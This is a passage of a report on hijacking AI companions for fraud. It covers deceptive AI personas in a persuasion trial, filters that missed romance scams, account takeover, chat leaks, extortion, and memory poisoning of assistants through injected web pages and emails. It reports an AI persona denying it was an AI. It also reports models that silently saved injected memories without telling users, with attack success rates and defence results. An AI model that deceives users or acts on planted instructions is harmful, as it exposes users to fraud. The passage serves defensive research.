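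The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. Volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007) and rated it higher on emotional trust and feelings of connection. Its small leads on reliability and trust in online conversation could be due to chance.

Several volunteers praised the AI as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, they accepted a simple apology for being forgetful. Its replies were so caring that one volunteer suspected it was an AI and asked, but believed its denial.

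The compliance figures are weaker evidence than the trust scores. The percentages are closest to 10 of the 22 volunteers obeying the AI and 4 obeying the human, a difference of about six people. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but report no test. Since everyone received both requests, a fair test looks only at the people who installed one app and not the other. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, six people installed only the AI's app, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four had refused the AI, the figure would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

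Other factors could explain the gap. A productivity app may have appealed to more people than a puzzle app, and the partners gave different reasons for asking people to install the apps. The human partners were also novices. Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail, so the trial does not show that AI outperforms professionals.

The request was also easy to agree to. Installing a free app takes a few minutes, and the partners had introduced themselves as members of the study team, so the volunteers had good reason to assume that the app was safe. Gressel and colleagues had ethical reasons for avoiding anything more harmful, and they caution that the 46% does not predict financial losses. But real scammers also get people to install an app before taking their money, so the trial did reproduce one step of the crime.

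After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people often recognize the signs of a deception only after learning of it. The volunteers may also have noticed that this partner was unusual, but if so, that did not make them distrust it or consider that it might be a machine.

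### Safety tools that missed the deception

The researchers also checked whether the companies' own safeguards would have stopped the AI partner. They gave its instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then asked each model whether it was an AI, phrasing the question five ways and repeating each version 20 times. None of the answers disclosed that it was, and a single line in the instructions had been enough to prevent it. Users of a companion already know that they are talking to an AI, so an honest answer would not protect them from a hijacker unless it also revealed who was controlling the companion.

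The researchers next tested three content filters, which developers use to detect harmful messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of the Hook and Line stages. Three experts in these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations for realism. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

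| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's abstract gives the detection rate for romance-baiting as 0.0%. The filters did flag some of these conversations, but Gressel and colleagues examined the flags and found that every one was a mistake and that no filter had recognized a scam. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed affectionate teasing as harassment.

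The filters checked for harmful messages, but each message in the romance-baiting conversations was friendly. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. A romance-baiting conversation contains neither until the Sinker stage, and the test conversations stopped before then. Gressel and colleagues suggest examining how a whole conversation develops, for instance whether it becomes intimate quickly and then turns to money. Their test does not show how the filters would have handled that shift to money.

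### The same request from a friend

The week-long trial built trust from nothing. An older experiment more closely resembles taking over an existing relationship. In *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues emailed Indiana University students a link to a website that asked for their university password. For some students, the email appeared to come from a friend, whom the researchers had identified from public pages on social networking sites. Others received it from a stranger with a university address.

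Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of the 94 who heard from the stranger. Using a friend's name made the request four and a half times as successful, even though the friends had not helped and the researchers had exchanged no messages with the students beforehand.

Because the request was the same, the difference is good evidence that people comply more readily with someone they know. A password is also more valuable than a free app. But the experiment did not measure how close the friends were, and some may have been only acquaintances. A link from someone you know is also more likely to interest you, whether or not you are fond of them. The result therefore shows how much a familiar identity helps an attacker, but not how much more a deep attachment would help.

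### What an attacker saves by inheriting trust

Suppose a third party gains control of a companion that someone has confided in for two years, as in the invented case of the savings. The attacker doesn't need a Hook, because the user already opens the app every evening. Most of the Line is also complete, since the user is fond of the companion and used to asking it for advice. The attacker therefore starts at about the point where a compound worker would hand the victim to a senior colleague. This comparison is so far only an argument, because the scammers in these studies played invented people and did not hijack companions.

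In the Myanmar division, about 260 of the 300 or so staff worked on the Hook and Line stages, and about 40 did everything else. If every worker cost the same, an attacker who could skip those two stages could handle seven to eight times as many victims with the same payroll.

However, syndicates pay trafficked workers little and presumably pay their senior specialists much more. If each senior specialist cost five times as much as an ordinary worker, an invented but not absurd ratio, the Hook and Line stages would account for 57% of the payroll. The same payroll would then cover only 2.3 times as many victims.

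Wages are also only part of the expense. A compound has to recruit, house, feed, train and guard its workers, and its managers pay local authorities for protection. Much of this spending depends on the size of the workforce, so dismissing most of the workers would save more than their wages. Some senior staff would no longer be needed either, because their job is to supervise the others. Counting these costs could bring the saving back up towards 87%, or above it.

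But the attacker must first get control of the companion. Stealing an account or planting a false memory takes effort and may fail, and buying a whole service takes capital. Even a successful attack may reach a user with no money, whereas compound workers drop such people early. Hijacking a companion is more efficient than grooming a stranger only when getting access to a user with money takes fewer resources than the Hook and Line work it replaces. Stored conversations would help the attacker find such users, since they may reveal who has savings and who is worried about them.

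Exploiting an existing attachment may also save an attacker less on labor if an AI can build trust with a stranger for almost nothing, since there would be few wages to avoid. The attacker would still save weeks or months of waiting and gain two years of real shared history, which even the best newly invented persona cannot offer.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from a romance scam is that a companion's user knows it is a machine. It has no hospital bills or airfare to pay, so most of the emergencies in Whitty's interviews would make no sense coming from it. The volunteers in the week-long trial trusted an AI they thought was a person, and they might have been less willing to do favors for one they knew was software. An investment tip avoids this problem because the money appears to be for the user's own benefit. A plea to save the companion from deletion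 might also avoid it.

Romance scam victims expect to meet their partner, and perhaps to marry, and each time this almost happens it seems closer. A user of an AI companion already has about as much of the relationship as they will ever get. An attacker who exploits that attachment therefore loses one of the scammer's main ways of extracting repeated payments, but doesn't have to explain why the two can never meet. The FTC's advice not to send money to someone you have never met in person is also of little use to these users, because they don't expect to meet the companion.

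An inherited relationship may also lack the groundwork for financial advice. Scammers present their personas as wealthy, experienced investors from early on, so that later advice about money seems natural. A companion that has spent two years discussing divorce and a sick parent has no such reputation, and its user might find it odd if it suddenly brought up trading platforms. This should matter less for a general assistant that already helps with household budgets.

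Moreover, the user of a hijacked companion can compare it with the genuine version, which a scam victim can't do because the person in the profile never existed. But the handovers in the scam compounds suggest that a careful successor can pass for the original, at least when the successor has the chat history and knows what the persona is supposed to want.

Romance scammers move their victims to private messaging apps, where they can keep returning with new stories for months. A hijacked companion, by contrast, stays on its deployer's service, and the deployer may notice the intrusion or restore the account before the user has paid more than once. An attacker who expects to be cut off has good reason to ask for one large payment, or to have the companion recommend that the user move somewhere the deployer cannot see.

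## Stolen accounts and leaked conversations

The most direct way to take over someone's companion is to log in as its user. This attack, known as account takeover, gives the thief access to the companion, its memories of the user and their past conversations. A leak from the deployer's servers usually exposes only the conversations, but it can affect hundreds of thousands of users at once.

### How a thief gets in

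People often use one password for several services. When criminals steal the password list from one of those services, they use software to try every email address and password on other sites. A user can therefore lose a companion because of a breach at a shop they have forgotten about. SpyCloud's *Inundated by Exposures* (2026), a security company's tally of what it recovered from criminal sources in 2025, lists 5.3 billion pairs of usernames and passwords, 65% more than the year before. It also lists 6.2 million logins and login cookies for AI tools.

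Infostealers, malware that steals login data, work even if the user has a different password for every account. They often come hidden in something the user wanted, such as a doctored copy of a computer game. They copy the passwords saved in the browser and the session data that keeps the user logged in between visits. A thief who loads this session data into another browser is logged in without needing a password or a second proof of identity. Okta, a company that sells login systems, describes browsers built for this purpose, which can also hide the thief's location.

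The largest figures for stolen chatbot logins overstate how many accounts a thief could open. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) counted more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins for sale in 2025, but none of the posted logins still worked. They matched malware infections and leaks from 2024 and earlier.

Okta has more recent figures on sessions. On August 2, 2026, criminals gave away data on the messaging app Telegram from 5,871 infected computers to attract paying customers. Of those computers, 34 held a total of 38 Character.AI sessions, 31 of which had not expired. For Anthropic, 164 of 561 sessions had not expired. Character.AI's sessions may last longer, which would be convenient for users but also useful to thieves. However, 38 is a small sample, and a service can cancel a session before its expiry date.

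Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealers Harvest 1.7 Billion Credentials in Six Months* reports that the security company Flashpoint recorded 7.4 million infected devices in the first half of 2026, up 27% on the previous six months. If Character.AI sessions were as common on those devices as in Okta's batch, thieves would have collected them from about 43,000 devices. This is a rough estimate, because Okta's batch was a free sample and may not be typical. Other users are exposed indirectly, because many apps let people log in with their Google account and about 71% of the computers in the batch held a Google session.

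The thieves mostly seem to want free use of the models. Kirk's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes sellers who offer AI access at 70% to 90% below the normal subscription price, partly by hijacking accounts. One software architect received a $25,000 bill for usage they had never authorized. The old chats come with a hijacked account, though the buyer may never open them. Infostealers can also take an assistant's memory directly. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026) describes malware that stole configuration files, keys and memory logs from OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant.

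A partner or relative can read the conversations without any of these tools, because companion apps usually stay logged in and anyone who can unlock the phone can open them. They can often open the user's email too and approve a password reset. Counts of stolen logins don't include this kind of access, and the intruder may want something other than money. A controlling partner, for example, could learn that the user is planning to leave.

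### The Meta support-bot case

Attackers can also gain access to an account by asking the service for it. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could resolve account problems, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. From about April 17, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking the chatbot to send password resets to their own email addresses.

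*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that the support tool had worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the new address matched the one on file. If so, the attackers succeeded because the software that should have enforced the rule was faulty, not because they persuaded the chatbot to break it. The reset link let them choose a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

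Meta discovered the attacks on May 31 and reported 20,225 potentially affected people to the attorney general of Maine. It counted accounts that had no two-factor authentication, had their passwords reset through the tool and had probably been hacked. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower because the real owners may have reset some of those passwords themselves. The stolen accounts included that of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the dormant Obama White House account, where the attackers posted AI-generated images. Meta disabled the tool, canceled the reset links and reset the affected passwords. It said it did not know whether the intruders had read any personal information.

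The attack in this case exploited weak account recovery rather than anyone's attachment to the support bot, which most victims had presumably never spoken to. The hackers advertised stolen usernames for sale, so they profited more from the usernames than from anyone's trust. However, the deployer of an AI companion could make the same mistake with its own account recovery, and an intruder would then find much more intimate records.

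### What a thief can do with the account

The least noticeable way to use a stolen account is to read its saved conversations, and a demonstration from October 2026 shows how much an outsider can learn from them. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how the security researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations with Eiliko, a small companion robot. He searched them for the word "suicide" and found users asking about death. The company's software had also written profiles of its users. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, and noted that she had trouble trusting her family and "currently feels isolated". Romance-baiting workers spend their first conversations with a target collecting this kind of information.

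A thief can also lock the user out by changing the password and the recovery address. An attached user would then lose the companion, a loss Replika users expected to mourn more than that of any other technology. The thief could demand money for the companion's return, or contact the user elsewhere while posing as the companion. The Instagram attackers locked people out, but ransoming a companion is so far hypothetical. A thief who wants to give the user financial advice through the companion has good reason not to lock the user out, because that would alert them.

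The thief could instead alter only the companion's persona or memory. Someone who is logged in can often do this in the settings, or by telling the companion to remember something. An outsider can sometimes plant a memory without access to the account. Azdoufal remotely altered the memory of an Eiliko and its model's answers, with the cooperation of its owner, a reporter from The Verge. The robot began calling the reporter by the wrong name, Martha, and said that their parents had died in a car crash. It also maintained that the Earth is flat, even after the reporter mentioned a teacher who disagreed.

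Some of the robot's safeguards still worked. It warned the reporter not to get into a stranger's car, though in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. The changes were deliberately absurd, so the demonstration shows that an outsider can control what a companion says, but not that a user would believe it. Tampering would be harder to notice if the companion gave an investment tip in its usual manner.

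Flaws in an app can allow the same kind of interference without a stolen login. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reports that one Android companion app would let a malicious app on the same phone read the user's history or insert fake messages into the chat. Oversecured withheld the app's name because the developer had not yet fixed the flaw, and described no attack on a real user.

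### The connected dolls of the 2010s

This problem appeared in toys before it appeared in language models. In December 2016, the Norwegian Consumer Council showed that a stranger could connect by Bluetooth to a nearby talking doll, My Friend Cayla, and speak to the child through it. Germany's telecommunications regulator banned the doll two months later. *Creepy Teddy Bears Leak Kids’ Voices to Strangers on the Internet* (Roberts, 2017) describes how CloudPets, stuffed animals that carried voice messages between parents and children, exposed the recordings to strangers online.

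Later robots had similar flaws. Kaspersky's *Vulnerabilities in a toy robot permitting snooping. Seriously* describes flaws that let attackers make video calls to a toy robot and steal the parent's account. Which?'s *Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed* describes a home robot through which an attacker could have watched a family and talked to them.

In these cases, the stranger spoke through the toy's speaker, and a child might have noticed an unfamiliar voice. The Eiliko robot, by contrast, spoke Azdoufal's changes as its own words. An attacker who can do that also gains whatever trust the child has in the character. Azdoufal said someone could have changed the whole fleet of robots at once.

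Better design can prevent some of this. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes how two researchers opened the administrators' control panel for Bondu, an AI toy, by logging in with ordinary Google accounts. They could read every child's conversations, along with birth dates, relatives' names and the name the child had given the toy. However, Bondu had built the system so that nobody could listen through the microphone or change the toy's replies during a live session. The panel did let the researchers update the toy's firmware, the software that runs it, so this protection may have been incomplete. Bondu closed the panel within ten minutes of receiving the details.

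### Leaked chats and evidence of misuse

Several recent leaks began with a server or database that the company had left open. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) describes an unprotected server that relayed messages for Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. Anyone with the link could read the messages and see how much some users had spent, according to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. 404 Media reports that wrong settings made it easy for anyone to register as an approved user of the database for Chat & Ask AI, a general chatbot app.

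Users may not know which company holds their conversations. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) describes an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, an intermediary that gives customers access to models from several companies. Its 17.6 million files included conversations between a large sex doll manufacturer's customer support chatbot and customers who had probably never heard of 302.ai.

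The MyLovely.AI leak was worse because the data ended up on a criminal forum. The service offers AI girlfriends and makes sexual images on request. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that the posted database contained users' email addresses alongside their exact requests. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*, an entry in a public register of breaches, lists more than 100,000 affected users.

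| Service and date | What outsiders could read | Who is known to have had access |
|---|---|---|
| Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, August to September 2025 | Intimate chats and photos of more than 400,000 users | The researchers who found the server |
| Chat & Ask AI, January 2026 | 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | The researcher who found the database |
| Bondu, January 2026 | Tens of thousands of children's conversations | Two researchers; the company's logs showed no other intruder |
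| MyLovely.AI, April 2026 | Nearly 70,000 explicit requests tied to user IDs | Readers of a dark-web forum |
| Eiliko, October 2026 | 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles | The researcher who found the flaws |
| 302.ai, October 2026 | More than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses | The researchers, who found no sign of malicious access |

Of these six leaks, only MyLovely.AI's is known to have reached criminals. The other archives may not have stayed private either, since a company can rule out earlier access only if it kept good logs. Misuse would also be hard to trace, because victims of a well-informed scammer rarely learn where the scammer got the information.

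### Extortion

Someone who has a user's intimate chats can threaten to send them to the user's family or employer. The threat relies on shame, so it could work even on a user who feels nothing for the companion. Malwarebytes warns MyLovely.AI users to expect sextortion, or demands for payment under threat of publishing sexual material. The leaked data would help extortionists do this, but the warning is a prediction and doesn't report actual cases. Spending records like those in the Chattee leak would also help extortionists choose people who can afford to pay.

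Another threat depends on the user's attachment. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest that a criminal could copy someone's companion, subject the copy to simulated torture and use the evidence to extort the user. They present the paper as speculative and cite a story by science fiction writer Ted Chiang for this threat, not a real case.

Some users might well take such a threat seriously. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer talk to it. The user had read that deleting the account would end the companion's existence and was unwilling to risk it. Chen and Hiniker found similar feelings of responsibility in their interviews.

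A thief with only the chat history might struggle to make a convincing copy of the companion, since they would have to imitate it on another model. But the victim couldn't easily check the thief's claim, so a forged transcript might be enough. The threat would therefore take little effort to make, but it would also be easy to dismiss as a bluff. It would also work only if the user cared about a copy they had never met, since the original companion would be unharmed.

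Threatening to delete the original seems more likely to work, because a thief who controls the account could do it and the user would lose a relationship they already value. The deployer could weaken this threat by keeping backups and restoring the companion to its state before the theft. Knox and colleagues worry that users will reset a companion to an earlier state to avoid resolving conflicts, but the same feature would help after a theft.

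### Defences and their gaps

Each of the usual defences protects against some of these routes and leaves others open.

| Defence | Reused password | Stolen session | Faulty account recovery | Someone with the unlocked phone | Leak from the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, with no password as a fallback | Stops it | No effect | Helps only if recovery cannot bypass it | Little effect | No effect |
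| Session tied to one device | No effect | Stops use on other devices | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fresh login before export or persona changes | No effect if the same password is enough | Limits the damage | Little effect | Helps if the person cannot pass the check | No effect |
| Short retention | Less to read | Less to read | Less to read | Less to read | Less to read |
| Encryption that only the user can unlock | Helps if the password alone cannot unlock it | Helps if the session cannot unlock it | Can keep old chats locked | Little effect | Makes stored chats unreadable |

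A passkey replaces the password with a secret key stored on the user's device or in a password manager. The key works only on the real site, so the user has no password to reuse or type into a fake login page. But Okta notes that passkeys do not stop a thief who already has a session. A newer technique ties the session to the device where the user logged in, so a copy does not work on other devices. Version 145 of Chrome for Windows, released in March 2026, can support this, but each service must also add support. Malware developers soon found ways around an earlier protection for browser data, which Google introduced in 2024.

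Deployers could also require a fresh login before anyone exports the archive or changes the companion's persona or saved memories. This would block a thief whose malware had stolen a login session but not the password. The thief could still read old conversations and perhaps change the companion's memory by talking to it. The case for this defence is based on how the attacks work, not on a measured reduction in harm.

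Deleting data early limits the damage from every route, including those nobody has discovered yet. If the companion in the invented case had kept conversations for only 30 days, a thief would have found one month of chats instead of two years. But users want a companion to remember them. A deployer could delete the conversations and keep a short summary, though the Eiliko profiles show that the summary may be the most useful part for a scammer. Bondu deleted its audio recordings after a set period, but the researchers could still read every transcript.

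Encryption that stops the deployer from reading chats is harder to provide for an assistant than for a messaging app, because the model has to read a message to answer it. The model would have to run on the user's own device or on sealed hardware that its operator cannot inspect, but this would protect users considerably. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. An outsider could bribe or deceive anyone with such access. Thacker makes a similar point about Bondu, where the whole team handled customer support and could see the children's data.

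This kind of encryption would also prevent the deployer from reading chats to look for scams. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for conversations that become intimate quickly and then turn to money, but the deployer could run that check only on the user's device or inside the sealed hardware.

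## False memories planted in an assistant

In memory poisoning, an outsider uses a web page, email or file to make an assistant save something false, usually through indirect prompt injection. The attack doesn't require a stolen login or a flaw in the deployer's servers.

### How an assistant remembers

A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so software stores its memories separately, typically as short notes such as "divorced, worried about savings". *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes two common ways of writing these notes. Either the model itself selects what to save during a conversation, as in ChatGPT, or a separate program called a memory manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep, as in Mem0, a memory system that developers can add to an assistant.

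Some systems keep the notes in plain text files, and others use a database that indexes them by meaning. When a new conversation starts, the system may show the model every note, search for the notes closest in meaning to the user's message, or have a second model pick the relevant ones. The model receives these notes as text alongside the message and uses both to write its reply. Unless the system records where each note came from, the model has no reliable way to tell the user's words from a stranger's.

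Pulipaka and colleagues express this in a simple notation. *M* is the set of stored memories. The user's input *U* combines a request *q* with any document *d* that comes with it. *W* writes memories, *R* retrieves them and *G* generates the reply. After the assistant has processed the input, the store becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

or the old memories plus whatever the writer adds. In a later conversation with a new input *U′*, the reply *y* is

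y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

The attacker controls only part of the document *d* and can't see the store, query the assistant or take part in the later conversation. For a false memory *m* to take effect, the writer must save it (injection), the retriever must select it for that conversation (retrieval), and the reply must follow it instead of what the user wanted (use).

### From demonstrations to planted recommendations

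In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to save false memories from outside content such as documents and web pages. He later planted a memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app send the user's future conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI closed that channel, but outside content could still create memories. In January 2026, the security company Radware published ZombieAgent, a demonstration that combined a planted memory with ChatGPT's newer access to services such as email, so that data kept leaking in later conversations. OpenAI had already fixed that flaw.

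Both of these were researchers' demonstrations, but in 2026 Microsoft's security team reported real attempts by companies to plant recommendations for themselves in assistants' memories. Some used website buttons that offered to summarize a page with AI and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. These companies were advertising rather than stealing, and the attempts don't show that any assistant saved the memory or that anyone bought anything because of it. But a fraudulent investment platform could use the same method.

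### Success rates in six models

Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage of the attack. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory, using news articles, legal filings, code and other material from 15 sources. In 500 pairs, the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal attributes. In the other 200, it was meant to make the assistant do something, such as send files to the wrong place. The researchers used one language model to draft a reusable hidden instruction and another to criticize its failures, repeating this until a version worked across many documents.

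They then tested 400 of the false memories, each in a new conversation without the original document. Half of these conversations were on a related subject. Another model judged whether the false memory had influenced the result. The table gives the results for memories about the user, and its last three columns cover only the related conversations.

| Model | Saved when the model writes its own memories | Saved when a separate manager writes them | Retrieved later | Used, if shown to the model | All three stages |
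|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% | Not reported |

The researchers first tested the stages separately, so that a model that rarely saved false memories would still yield enough cases for the later stages. For the last column, they followed the same cases from beginning to end and counted every failure, so that column is not the product of the others.

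A separate manager usually made the attack harder, because the false memory had to get through the model's reply and then the manager's selection. Claude saved far fewer false memories than the other models, but once a false memory was stored, Claude used it more often than either GPT model did. Claude was also the most likely to alert the user. In 42% of the cases where it saved nothing, it openly refused the hidden request, whereas the GPT models and Kimi sometimes identified the request in their hidden reasoning and then answered without mentioning it.

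Memories meant to trigger actions were harder to plant. Claude saved only 6.5% of them, and the rate for all three stages ranged from 3% on Claude to 66% on Kimi. When such a memory was already in their context, assistants acted on it 60–89% of the time in related tasks, or 33–53% when unrelated tasks are included. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 60–89% as the rate at which assistants retrieved these memories.

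Whether a false memory was retrieved and used depended most on its relevance to the conversation. In unrelated conversations, the manager retrieved only 3–8% of the false memories about the user, and the models used at most 6% even when they were given all of them. Memories that promoted a product or brand had the most influence, affecting 41.5% of conversations on average across both halves of the test, followed by false personal attributes at 40%. The models tended to treat an invented health condition or money problem as real and adjust their advice to fit.

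The researchers also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the companies' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. This shows that the real products were vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would succeed, because these attacks had already worked in the laboratory.

### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an assistant running on GPT-5.5 to summarize a web page, and the page leads it to save a false memory that the user trusts a certain financial adviser. Weeks later, the user asks where to get help with their savings. Applying the study's rates for GPT-5.5 in related conversations gives, as an illustration:

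100.0% saved × 95.0% retrieved × 61.1% used = 58.0%

The rates can be multiplied because each applies only to the cases that passed the stage before. The study did not test this particular memory, and each rate comes from about 100 cases, so the true figure for a given adviser could be quite different.

A user who worries about money will probably raise it more than once. If the outcome of each conversation were independent, there would be about a 93% chance of the adviser coming up at least once in three conversations about savings. The outcomes are probably not independent, since a memory that goes unused in one conversation is more likely to go unused in another, so the real figure should be between 58% and 93%. In unrelated conversations with GPT-5.5, the rate for all three stages was 0%, and on most evenings the user would notice nothing odd.

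The calculation leaves out whether the assistant reads the attacker's page and whether the user takes the advice. If one user in a hundred shared the page and each user had one conversation about money, 10,000 users would receive about 58 recommendations in total. A real attacker would therefore want a page that many people share, or a way to send the text to a chosen person.

### An email that hides its own effect

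Anyone who knows a person's address can send them an email, and some assistants read the inbox on a schedule while their user does something else. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false memory without the assistant telling the user. They trained a language model to write such emails by rewarding it when a simulated assistant saved the memory and gave the user no sign of having done so.

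The researchers delivered the emails through a working mail server, mixed in with ordinary messages. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the memory, revealed nothing and acted on it in a separate conversation. In 56 test cases with scheduled inbox checks, the attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five simpler, hand-written versions of the attack never succeeded against either agent.

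These rates somewhat overstate the attacker's success. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behavior when inserted directly. If all the discarded memories would have failed, the 87.5% rate would fall to about 47% of the original 200. The selection matters less for secrecy. In the scheduled checks, OpenClaw saved 96.4% of the false memories and never gave the user any sign of the attack.

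MiniMax-M2.5 saved 98.2% of the false memories when the user asked for the inbox check, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4% of cases because the model tended to narrate its steps. The researchers expect this partial, accidental protection to weaken as developers train assistants to work more quietly.

### Whether existing memories protect the user

Most of these experiments used new or lightly filled memory stores, whereas a long-standing user may have hundreds of true memories. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a few true memories can make an attack much less likely to succeed. They studied an assistant for hospital staff who share one memory store. An attacker posing as an ordinary user tried to make the assistant confuse one patient's records with another's. With an empty store, the attack succeeded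 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six true memories in the store, two of them about the same patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

The true memories often kept the false one from being retrieved, because the assistant retrieved only the three memories whose wording was most similar to the new question. When it retrieved ten, the attack's success rate rose again to 38% and 27.27%. The test used small, old models and a single pair of patients, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current assistants.

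Pulipaka and colleagues found almost no such protection at the first stage. Averaged over several attacks and defences, GPT-5.5 saved 28.5% of false memories when its store was empty and 28.4% when it was not. In a search of 40 to 60 memories, the false one ranked among the top five at least 90% of the time when the conversation was related to it. The two studies are compatible if true memories help mainly when they cover the same point as the false one. Two years of conversations about money worries might not mention a particular investment platform, and an attacker can choose a subject the user has never discussed. True memories also can't crowd out a false one in a system that shows the model every memory.

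### Filters and screening before saving

Scanning incoming text for hidden instructions is the most obvious defence, but it can miss most planted memories. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested it on office assistants with five memory designs and four language models. Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the attackers' false memories, and about 60% of the attacks later changed the assistants' behaviour. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of the attacks. When asked to look for injections, ChatGPT caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request.

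Other filters had similar trouble with the hidden emails. One that inspects each message missed about 92% of them. Another, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw but only 40% of those on the Claude Code agent. Pulipaka and colleagues had much better results with a scanner based on the open model Gemma-4-26B, which flagged at least 99.9% of poisoned documents and no clean ones. However, they tested it on 20 fairly explicit types of hidden instruction. A sentence like "the user trusts this adviser" looks harmless, and a filter would need some way to tell that it was false.

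Making a memory filter stricter can make the assistant less useful. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested a language model that scored each memory for signs of malice. At a setting that let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of disguised attacks also succeeded. A setting strict enough to keep that rate below 5% blocked two-thirds of legitimate actions. Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that scored how far to trust each memory. On GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, so the assistant remembered nothing new. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 memories with a perfect score, 54 of which were poisoned.

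Torres and colleagues did better by asking more specific questions. In their strictest version, a language model rates each candidate memory on seven points, including whether it could change the assistant's behavior, how trustworthy its source is and whether it contradicts other memories. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a decision, and a second model checks whether the attacker has manipulated the first. Together with another check at retrieval, this cut the attacks' average success rate to below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The assistants lost little accuracy in recalling facts or using their tools, but each saved memory needs up to two extra model calls. The researchers did not test attackers who know the checklist and write their text to pass it.

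### Instructions that tell the model to be careful

A deployer can also tell the model to ignore any request in a document to save a memory. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a short warning, a longer one that they improved automatically against known attacks, and the short warning combined with labels marking each document as untrusted. They then let the attacker adapt to each defence. The table shows how often models that write their own memories saved a false memory about the user.

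| Model | No defence | Improved warning | Improved warning, attacker adapts | Short warning and labels, attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 56.4% |

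Neither defence works for every model, but a deployer only needs one that works for the model it uses. With the better defence for each model, the adapted attack would succeed at most 3% of the time on five of the six models. That is a large improvement from adding a few paragraphs of text, although a more persistent attacker might succeed more often.

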